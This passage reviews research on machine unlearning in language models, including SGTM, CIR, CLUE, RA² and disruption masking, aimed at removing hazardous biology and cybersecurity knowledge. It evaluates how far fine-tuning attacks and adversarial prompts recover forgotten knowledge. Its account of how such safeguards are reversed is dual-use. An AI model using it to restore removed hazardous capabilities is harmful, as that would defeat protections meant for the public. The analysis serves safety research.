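Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter variant called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and treated the biology articles, 3.7% of the text, as the forget set. In each of the 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. This comes to about 1.7% of the model's weights. The treatment of an article depended on its label:

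| Articles | During prediction | Weights that learn from them |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All weights active | Reserved weights only |
| A random 10% of the others | Reserved weights set to zero | All except the reserved weights |
| The remaining 90% of the others | All weights active | All weights |

The second row trains the model to handle other topics without the reserved weights. After training, the team set those weights to zero.

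Raw losses are hard to interpret, so Shilov and colleagues converted each one into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less training compute. After removal, the penalty was 99% on biology, 38% on adjacent topics (medicine, chemistry and the environment) and 5% on general topics. Leaving the biology articles out of training gave a penalty of about 95% on biology but only 7% on adjacent topics. By this measure, SGTM damaged adjacent knowledge much more than leaving out the articles did. Absorption may explain part of this, because medical articles contain biology that could have ended up in the reserved weights.

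The model was also slow to relearn the removed knowledge. The team retrained the whole model on a mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. This took 350 steps after SGTM, compared with 50 after RMU and 325 for the model that had never trained on the biology articles.

However, the SGTM model had learned biology poorly even before removal, when its compute penalty on the subject was already 85%. RMU had the harder task of removing knowledge from a model that had learned biology normally. A looser version of SGTM, with more reserved neurons and some weights that all articles could update, had a penalty of 30% before removal and 88% afterwards.

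### Six models with different degrees of separation

To vary entanglement, Wybitul and colleagues trained six models of the same size on the same Wikipedia data, with SGTM active for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They left the reserved weights in place and applied ordinary unlearning methods to every model, without giving those methods any information about where biology was stored.

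Before unlearning, they applied their three entanglement measures to the models' final-layer vectors. On all three measures, biology moved further from both adjacent and unrelated topics as the share of SGTM training rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the models form two groups of three rather than an evenly spaced series. As a control, they measured the separation between adjacent and unrelated topics, which SGTM treats alike. This also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much as the separation between biology and unrelated topics.

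The three unlearning methods work in different ways:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which Lee and colleagues also used, acts on biology here while the model trains on the retain set.
- Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on the retain set and rewards distance from the original weights. It never uses the forget set.
- RMU acts on the vectors in layer 7 here, and also holds those for retained text in place. It changes MLP weights in layers 5 to 7.

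The team ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds, and kept the settings that gave the best retention at each level of forgetting. They compared the models at a 0.4 rise in biology loss, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. The table shows how much more the loss on other text rose in the model without SGTM than in the most separated models.

| Method | Cost on unrelated topics | Cost on adjacent topics |
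|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times higher | About 4 times higher |
| WDR | About 1.3 times higher, error ranges overlap | Slightly higher, error ranges overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times higher | No clear order |

The result is clearest for WGA. It did less damage to the three models with the most SGTM training than to the other three, on both unrelated and adjacent topics. The adjacent topics are particularly informative because none of the methods trained on them, so they are like most benign facts, which no retain sample protects.

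The one-step formula for damage doesn't apply directly to WDR, because there is no gradient from the forget set. Overlap could still matter, because training on the retain set would tend to preserve any biology that relies on the same weights, so the model might have to move further before it forgot the rest. The small difference is in the expected direction but is weak evidence by itself.

RMU caused very little damage, about a hundred times less than WDR. The model with 20% SGTM training didn't fit the pattern. Its entanglement was close to the ordinary model's, but the damage to unrelated topics was about as low as in the most separated models. Wybitul and colleagues think the damage to adjacent topics was too small for them to detect an order.

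### One model at each level

The five seeds apply only to the unlearning runs. The team trained one model at each level of SGTM, so the error ranges do not include variation between models trained at the same level. Unlearning could by chance be unusually easy or hard in one of the six models, which might explain the irregular RMU result.

If SGTM had no effect and every ordering of the six models were equally likely, the WGA pattern, in which the three models with the most SGTM show the least damage, would occur one time in 20. The other methods do not independently confirm this pattern, because they started from the same six models. Training several models at each of two SGTM levels, such as 0% and 100%, would give stronger evidence than training one model at each of six levels.

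### What else SGTM changed

Wybitul and colleagues call their result direct evidence that entanglement is one cause of side effects, but acknowledge that SGTM may have changed other properties of the models. Three such changes could affect the result.

SGTM both separates biology from other topics and concentrates it in a small set of weights. In a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues found that text in the language they wanted to remove produced gradients mainly in the reserved weights, even with no mask. An unlearning method that follows the forget gradient may therefore act mostly on the reserved weights without being given their location. The damage could have fallen because of this concentration, the separation of the vectors, or both.

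This matters more for the claim that entangled representations cause the damage than for the general claim about mechanism overlap, because two topics that use different weights have less mechanism overlap by definition. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need models that store biology in the same small number of weights but differ in how much their biology vectors overlap with those of other topics.

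SGTM also trained the models to work without the reserved weights, by setting those weights to zero for a tenth of the articles on other topics. Damaging them should therefore do little harm to performance on those topics. This again counts as reduced dependence on shared weights, but the final-layer measures could miss it.

The most separated models probably also knew less biology. The fully masked model used the same settings that gave Shilov and colleagues a compute penalty of 85% before removal. Measuring each model from its own starting loss doesn't make the tasks equal, because the same rise in loss undoes a smaller share of the learning when the starting loss is higher. Suppose loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.1 and an ordinary model starts at a loss of 3. A rise of 0.4 would undo about 71% of its effective compute, compared with 65% for a model with the 85% penalty.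 That difference seems too small to explain a fourfold gap, but weakly learned knowledge might also be easier to disturb. A fairer comparison would first train all the models to the same biology loss.

### From whole domains to individual facts

The experiment compares biology with large groups of other topics, so it can't show which individual facts an update will damage. The entanglement measures also cover only the final layer, while RMU changes weights in layers 5 to 7. Two facts could overlap heavily in those layers even if the texts that contain them have clearly separate vectors in the final layer.

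The models are also much smaller than those developers deploy, and knowledge may overlap differently in larger models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for attention heads that support hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, all three subjects depended on the same one or two heads, which seemed to handle multiple-choice knowledge questions in general. The study found no such heads in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. An overlap measure might therefore mostly reflect question format in a small model and something else in a larger one.

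SGTM itself may work better as models grow. In the stories experiment, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Gradient routing is also practical in larger models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to small added modules in models of up to 32 billion weights, but did not test side effects on facts.

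### Changing the overlap between keys

Another way to vary overlap is to change the facts in the update instead of the model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, a study of why models lose old facts when they learn new ones. Most of their experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B.

They first checked that learning new facts caused the losses. They fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of questions it could and could not already answer, then tested it on other facts it had known reliably. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78%. When the training included only known facts, accuracy finished at 96%.

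They then invented places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million realistic names, accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 percentage points, but with a million identifiers it fell by no more than 4.

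In two intermediate conditions, the team replaced one or two tokens of each realistic name with tokens from identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine between the vectors for the invented places and those for real cities. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Names of the invented places | Average cosine with real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
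| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The damage ranked in the same order as the cosines, and the type of answer made little difference. With a million new facts, realistic place names caused losses of 38 to 41 points whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels. Identifiers caused losses of 4 points with all three types of answer.

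This is better evidence than a correlation between existing facts, because Kaplan and colleagues controlled the names and kept the question, the relation and the number of facts the same. But changing a name changes the text as well as the vectors. Realistic names contain tokens that also occur in the names of real cities, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of internal overlap from that of similar spelling. The SGTM experiment avoids this problem by keeping the text the same, but it has to change the whole model.

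### The associative-memory account

Kaplan and colleagues explain their results by treating the model's store of facts as a single matrix W. Each subject x has a key kₓ and each possible answer y has a direction u_y. The score for an answer is u_y · Wkₓ, and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

A training step on a new fact with key k_j and answer a adds

η (u_a − ū) k_jᵀ

to W, where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the model's current probabilities. For a stored subject with key k_h, the score of answer y then changes by

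η × u_y · (u_a − ū) × (k_j · k_h)

The last factor is the overlap between the keys. If the keys have length 1 and an overlap of 0.7, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece raises Milan's score for Greece 70% as much as it raises Bergadena's. The model gets Milan wrong if Milan's score for Greece becomes higher than its score for Italy. This is the earlier first-order calculation for gradient steps, applied to learning instead of forgetting.

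With many new facts, the changes partly cancel. In this account, the chance of losing a stored fact rises as the following ratio falls:

margin / (η √(S/d))

where S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the stored key and all the new keys, and d is the number of dimensions. Doubling every overlap therefore has the same effect as learning four times as many facts. The ratio also implies that facts with small margins are the most at risk. In the first experiment, accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts that the model had answered inconsistently, compared with about 13 points on those it had known reliably.

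The formula fails if we use the measured cosines directly. For a million identifiers with an average cosine of 0.45, S would be at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 realistic names, S could not exceed 10,000, because no squared cosine is above 1. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the realistic names caused a drop of 10.3. Much of the cosine may come from a component that all keys share, in which case only the remainder would matter. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as predicting the order of damage, not its size. Their proof also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, which isn't true when the answers are countries.

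The effect of overlap depends on the training objective. The team repeated the test with 10,000 realistic names but penalised changes in the model's output probabilities relative to an earlier copy of the model. The losses fell from about 10 points to about 3, and the model still learned the new facts. Penalising changes in the weights instead left the losses near 10 points. The overlap between the keys before training was the same in each case.

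### How learning differs from unlearning

In the associative-memory account, a step of gradient ascent reverses the sign of the update, so unlearning weakens an existing answer instead of adding a competing one. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece puts Milan at risk because Milan's correct answer is different. Unlearning that Athens is in Greece would lower the score for Greece in nearby facts, which could make the model forget which country Sparta is in but should do little harm to Milan. Key overlap alone would not distinguish Sparta from Milan, so a measure for unlearning would also need to compare the answers.

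The updates that teach a new fact also shrink as the model learns it, whereas gradient ascent keeps changing the weights after the model has lost the old answer. NPO slows these later updates, and training on a retain set also alters them. The invented places had no earlier links to anything in the model, while a real forget set consists of facts that the model learned together with the benign ones around them.

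Researchers could adapt the naming experiment to test unlearning. They could teach a model about places with all four kinds of name, then apply NPO to one kind at a time and measure any further loss on real cities in the same countries. Doing this in several copies of the model would show whether the damage still followed the order of the cosines.

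## Can side effects be reduced by acting on the overlap?

If unlearning damages benign facts through shared mechanisms, a method could measure the overlap and act on it to limit the damage. Disruption masking and CIR are designed to avoid updating the shared parts. Adaptive neighbourhood sampling allows some damage, then repairs it by training more on the benign facts most at risk. RA² moves the model's representations of forget-set text towards internal vectors that the model already uses for other text. CLUE both avoids and repairs damage by leaving some components unchanged and training others on forget and retain data together.

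### Disruption masking

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* describes a test in which making a model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" also made it unlearn "The capital of Italy is Rome" about 75% as strongly. The false statement "The capital of Italy is Paris" did not become less likely, and the effect on languages with other alphabets was very weak. The report attributes these results to the model mostly forgetting how to interpret the English word "capital".

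Disruption masking changes a weight only if the change should also help the retain set. Let u be the gradient of the loss that unlearning minimises (for gradient ascent, this is the forget gradient with its sign reversed), and let r be the gradient of the loss on some retain examples. Weight i then changes by

Δwᵢ = −η uᵢ if uᵢ and rᵢ have the same sign, and by 0 otherwise

where η is the step size. To a first approximation, every permitted change lowers the retain loss.

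Suppose a model has four weights, with u = (2, 3, −1, 2) and r = (1, −2, −2, −1). The signs agree at weights 1 and 3, so the masked update changes only those two. The table compares it with an unmasked update and with A-GEM, a method from continual learning that removes the part of u along r. The last column is for a benign fact outside the retain set, whose gradient is (1, −3, −1, 0).

| Update | Change in unlearning loss | Change in retain loss | Change in benign fact's loss |
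|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | −18η | +4η | +6η |
| A-GEM | −16.4η | 0 | +2.4η |
| Disruption masking | −5η | −4η | −3η |

A-GEM keeps most of the forgetting and leaves the retain loss unchanged, but it still harms the benign fact. The mask reduces forgetting per step by 72%, but it protects both the retain loss and the benign fact. It protects the benign fact because that fact's gradient has the same signs as r at the weights that change, even though the sizes differ. The masked update would still harm a benign fact whose gradient had the opposite signs at those weights.

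This may explain why the progress report found that A-GEM helped but disruption masking worked better. In the headline result, MUDMAN, a method that combines the mask with meta-learning, outperformed TAR by 40% after fine-tuning attacks. The meta-learning trains a copy of the model to recover the unwanted ability, so that unlearning can keep finding it. Because the 40% figure reflects both the mask and the meta-learning, it does not show how much the mask contributed.

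In the discussion below the report, a reader suspected that the relearning had been too short and noted that accuracy on hazardous questions had fallen surprisingly little. The reply was that the drop was indeed "underwhelming", mainly because the method was still not selective enough.

The team also tried locating the unwanted circuit once and unlearning it for the rest of the run. This worked about as well as meta-learning at first, but the circuit later seemed to become outdated. This is another sign that overlap measured before unlearning may not hold for a whole run.

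### Removing common directions with CIR

Sondej and Yang (2025) argue in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that masks on individual weights miss much of the overlap. One token's update to a weight matrix is an output gradient times an input activation. A shared part of the activation therefore causes interference across a whole column of the matrix, and a shared part of the gradient causes interference across a whole row.

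They tested this on a single matrix by unlearning France's capital, using Italy's capital to decide what to filter out. They then measured the effect on Spain's capital and on a paraphrase of the forgotten fact. When they masked individual weights, the harm to the Spain fact was 33% of the effect on the paraphrase. Masking whole rows and columns reduced this to 5%, because the exact weights at risk differed between Italy and Spain but the rows and columns were mostly the same.

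CIR removes directions instead of rows and columns, since several features can share one coordinate. It first subtracts the part of an activation a that lies along the mean activation, then the parts along the principal components, which are the directions in which activations vary most:

a′ = a − (a · m) m

a_pure = a′ − Σ (a′ · PCᵢ) PCᵢ

Here m is the mean scaled to length 1. CIR does the same to the output gradients and calculates the update from the two results.

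For example, suppose the forgotten fact has the activation (5, 2, 1), a benign fact has (5, 2, 0.5), and the first two coordinates are the common directions. An ordinary update changes the layer's output for the benign fact by 98% as much as for the forgotten one (29.5/30). After the collapse, a_pure is (0, 0, 1), and the benign fact's output changes by 50% as much. If the benign activation were (5, 2, 0), its output wouldn't change at all. AlphaEdit's null-space projection is similar, but it removes directions that preserved facts use, whereas CIR worked best with directions calculated from the forget texts. That could be a problem when the aim is to remove a whole subject, because the forget texts may have the subject itself in common.

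Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients. Removing anywhere between 12 and 48 components gave similar results, but removing the first few activation components was crucial. This fits the earlier point that much of the similarity between facts comes from a component they all share.

CIR was tested on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions, and unlearning was stopped when the loss on general Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. The model was then attacked by fine-tuning it for 100 epochs on other facts from the same subject. After this attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy was over 30 times that of Circuit Breakers, which did better than the other baseline, gradient difference. Circuit Breakers trains the model's internal vectors on forget texts away from their original directions.

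These baselines were weak. Under the same 0.1% limit, neither lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so Sondej and Yang allowed them 3%. The claim that CIR disrupts the model 30 times less is therefore just the ratio of the two limits. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points, so the other 30-fold figure means that the best baseline kept a reduction of about three points at most. Sondej and Yang did not compare CIR with TAR or MUDMAN. CIR also uses a different loss and some retain training, so the collapse does not account for the whole advantage. The limit on side effects covers only general text, not benign facts close to the forget set.

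### Dividing components with CLUE

*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extracts one circuit from the forget set and another from the retain set to find which components unlearning can change without breaking the retain circuit. It classifies the connections in these circuits as logical gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, while an OR gate needs only one. A solver then looks for a value for each component, 1 to leave it as it is or 0 to change it, that together switch the forget circuit off and keep the retain circuit on.

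Sharing a component does not always force a choice between forgetting and retention. Suppose the retain circuit is B AND C, so both must be 1. If the forget circuit is A AND B, setting A to 0 is enough to switch it off, and B can stay at 1. If the forget circuit is A OR B, switching it off requires both A and B to be 0. But the retain circuit needs B to be 1, so B is then a conflict component.

Many components of a transformer add their outputs together, which is neither AND nor OR. Chen and colleagues treat addition as OR in the forget circuit and as AND in the retain circuit. This is cautious because it requires changing every forget input and keeping every retain input, but it should produce more conflicts.

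The first stage of training updates only the forget components for one epoch, using only the forget loss. The second updates only the conflict components for five epochs, using both losses. The experiments cover hazardous biology, cybersecurity and harmful responses, on two models with 7 billion weights. Chen and colleagues report better forgetting and retention than earlier localisation methods while changing fewer weights.

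The four localisation baselines include WAGLE, which did worse than random selection in the tests by Lee and colleagues, but they do not include random selection itself. Beating them is therefore weak evidence that CLUE found the right components. The retain sets are also very different from the forget sets. They test pronouns, sentiment, entailment and logic, and Chen and colleagues chose them partly because distinct tasks make specific circuits easier to see. CLUE's circuits treat a whole MLP layer as one component, so two facts about similar subjects would probably share most components, leaving few that are safe to change without retain data.

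The measures of forgetting are accuracy, how similar the answers are to the originals, and a test of whether the model still treats the forget set as training data. None of them involves retraining the model.

### More training on close neighbours

Retain training usually samples every example equally often, although most are in little danger. *What Should LLMs Forget* introduces adaptive neighbourhood sampling, which ranks retain examples by the distance of their internal vectors from the forget set and samples the closest ones more often. An example's weight is

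w = 1 + β · max(0, 1 − rank / n)

where n is the number of examples that get extra weight and β sets how much. With 1,000 retain examples, n = 100 and β = 3, the closest example has a weight of 3.97, the 50th has 2.5, and everything from the 100th onwards has 1. The closest tenth then makes up about 22% of the samples instead of 10%.

The distance accounts for how much the forget vectors vary in each direction, and the program calculates it only once. Its ranking barely changed during training (rank correlation 0.998), so the distance seems more stable than the gradient overlap that Chen, Niu and colleagues tracked in image classifiers.

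The study tested the sampling as part of a method that uses reinforcement learning to make Llama-3-8B refuse questions about chosen real people. The table shows the effect of adding the sampling with two training algorithms. All scores measure how closely answers match the correct wording.

| Training | Neighbouring facts (higher is better) | Forgotten facts (lower is better) | Forgotten facts, adversarial prompts (lower is better) |
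|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.6 | 76.9 | 74.7 |
| PPO, equal sampling | 61.6 | 24.0 | 26.8 |
| PPO, adaptive sampling | 67.7 | 23.7 | 32.5 |
| GRPO, equal sampling | 65.3 | 22.1 | 31.5 |
| GRPO, adaptive sampling | 71.1 | 22.6 | 34.0 |

With both PPO and GRPO, adaptive sampling recovered about a quarter of the loss on neighbouring facts and hardly changed overall forgetting. But adversarial prompts extracted more of the forgotten facts, an increase of 5.7 points with PPO and 2.5 with GRPO. Training on close neighbours may have partly repaired mechanisms that are also used to recall the forgotten facts. These differences could also be noise, and the study did not test relearning.

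The results show that weighting by distance helps, but the internal distance may not be necessary, because ranking by text similarity might have chosen much the same neighbours.

### Redirecting forget-set text with RA²

RMU gives the vectors for hazardous text a random destination. RA², by Ling and colleagues, chooses one that later layers can still process.

The method collects internal vectors from ordinary retain text and keeps 5,000 of them, called anchors, spread across the range. For each token of forget text, it finds the nearest few anchors (three in Zephyr-7B) and gives the closer ones more weight. If v is the token's vector, r_j an anchor and α_j its weight, the loss is

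Σ α_j (1 − cosine(v, r_j))

Minimising this turns v towards the anchors. A second loss keeps the vectors for retain text close to their original values one layer higher.

In the main test, putting a WMDP question before each MMLU question greatly reduced RMU's score. The same change lowered the unmodified Zephyr model's score from 58.1% to 55.9%, so distraction from the extra question can explain only a little of RMU's drop.

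The table gives results for Zephyr-7B. The WMDP score is the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores. Random guessing would score 25% on every test.

| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 27.0% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| RA² | 29.4% | 56.6% | 41.8% |
| NPO | 29.9% | 54.2% | 45.3% |
| NPO with RA² | 29.8% | 57.3% | 49.1% |

RA² did much better than RMU, but NPO did better still on MMLU after a WMDP question, with almost the same amount of forgetting. The paper's main comparison leaves out NPO, which makes RA² look stronger than it is. Adding RA² to NPO improved both MMLU scores, so the redirection seems to help.

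Ling and colleagues also reversed the update, pushing the vectors away from the anchors and changing nothing else. The MMLU score after a WMDP question fell to about 25%, while the score on MMLU alone stayed the same. This is good evidence that it matters where the vectors are pushed. However, the size of the benefit depends on how far unlearning goes. At the default strength, RA² scored 30.6% on WMDP and 44.6% on MMLU after a WMDP question. Increasing the strength by a third lowered these scores to 28.1% and 32.6%. A reversed update with similar forgetting (28.3% on WMDP) scored 25.5% on MMLU after a WMDP question, so RA²'s lead at that level was only about seven points.

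Most MMLU questions are unrelated to hazardous biology, so the test measures whether the model can use benign knowledge in a hazardous context. It provides little evidence about the model's knowledge of benign facts close to the forget set. Of the five methods, only adaptive neighbourhood sampling was tested mainly on such facts.

RA² may also leave much of the hazardous knowledge in place. In Zephyr, it changes MLP weights only in layers 5 to 8 of 32, so any facts stored in later layers remain there. Ling and colleagues checked that the forgetting survived compression of the weights to 8 and 4 bits, but this is a much milder test than retraining. RMU changes a similar part of a model, and Shilov and colleagues reversed its unlearning with brief retraining.

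### What sparing the shared parts leaves behind

A fact targeted for unlearning may depend on parts of the model it shares with benign facts. Suppose an MLP layer contributes four units of evidence for an answer, three along directions shared with benign facts and one along a direction specific to this fact. An update restricted to the specific direction can remove its one unit and leave the other three. It can also subtract four units along that direction, which brings the total evidence to zero but leaves the shared evidence in place.

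CLUE's logic has the same problem. When the forget circuit is A AND B, changing A stops the answer but leaves B's contribution in place. Later training might then bring the answer back by restoring only A.

Sondej and Yang argue the opposite, that damaging shared parts makes unlearning easy to reverse. If a model stops answering "Paris" because it no longer understands "capital", retraining it on other capitals, such as Madrid and Rome, will restore that understanding and bring back "Paris" too. They compared 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. After the attack, accuracy on hazardous questions rose no higher than it had been during unlearning when the retain loss was 0.1% above its starting value. The attack didn't undo forgetting from before that point, but it usually could undo later forgetting.

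This is some of the best evidence that avoiding overlap can make removal last longer. However, Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error on these runs, so it needs testing on new ones. The threshold also separates early changes from late ones, and late changes might be easier to reverse for a reason other than overlap.

Both arguments could be right, because they concern different ways of recovering a fact. Retraining on other capitals can repair shared parts, but it does not train the model to undo a cancellation specific to Paris. A method could pass this retraining test and still leave three of the four units in the weights. Probes, optimised prompts or retraining on partial hints about the same fact would be more likely to reveal them.

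Sparing shared parts may also limit how much a method can forget. When Sondej and Yang let CIR disrupt the model by up to 1% on the cybersecurity questions, it gained very little extra forgetting. This limit may not matter much for isolated facts. In the discussion below the progress report, its team describes an early version of the same idea that lowered WMDP accuracy from 40% to 28%, close to guessing, with a tiny rise in retain loss. The team also tried to remove a tendency to make threats, but fine-tuning brought it back, seemingly slightly more slowly than with the baseline. The team had predicted in the report that tendencies would be harder than facts to separate from general abilities.

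Separating a subject from other knowledge during pretraining would make this choice less severe, but it has to happen before the model learns the subject. Wybitul and colleagues point out that studies of methods like CIR and CLUE vary the algorithm and keep the model fixed, so they test the role of entanglement only indirectly.

CIR could test the trade-off more directly, because the number of collapsed components controls how much of the shared space it spares. Researchers could run it with 0, 6, 24 and 100 components and stop every run at the same level of forgetting. They could then measure the damage to neighbouring facts, how much of the forgotten knowledge returns after retraining on other facts, and how well probes can still read the forgotten facts. If sparing shared parts leaves knowledge behind, collapsing more components should reduce the damage but make the forgotten facts easier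 for probes to read.
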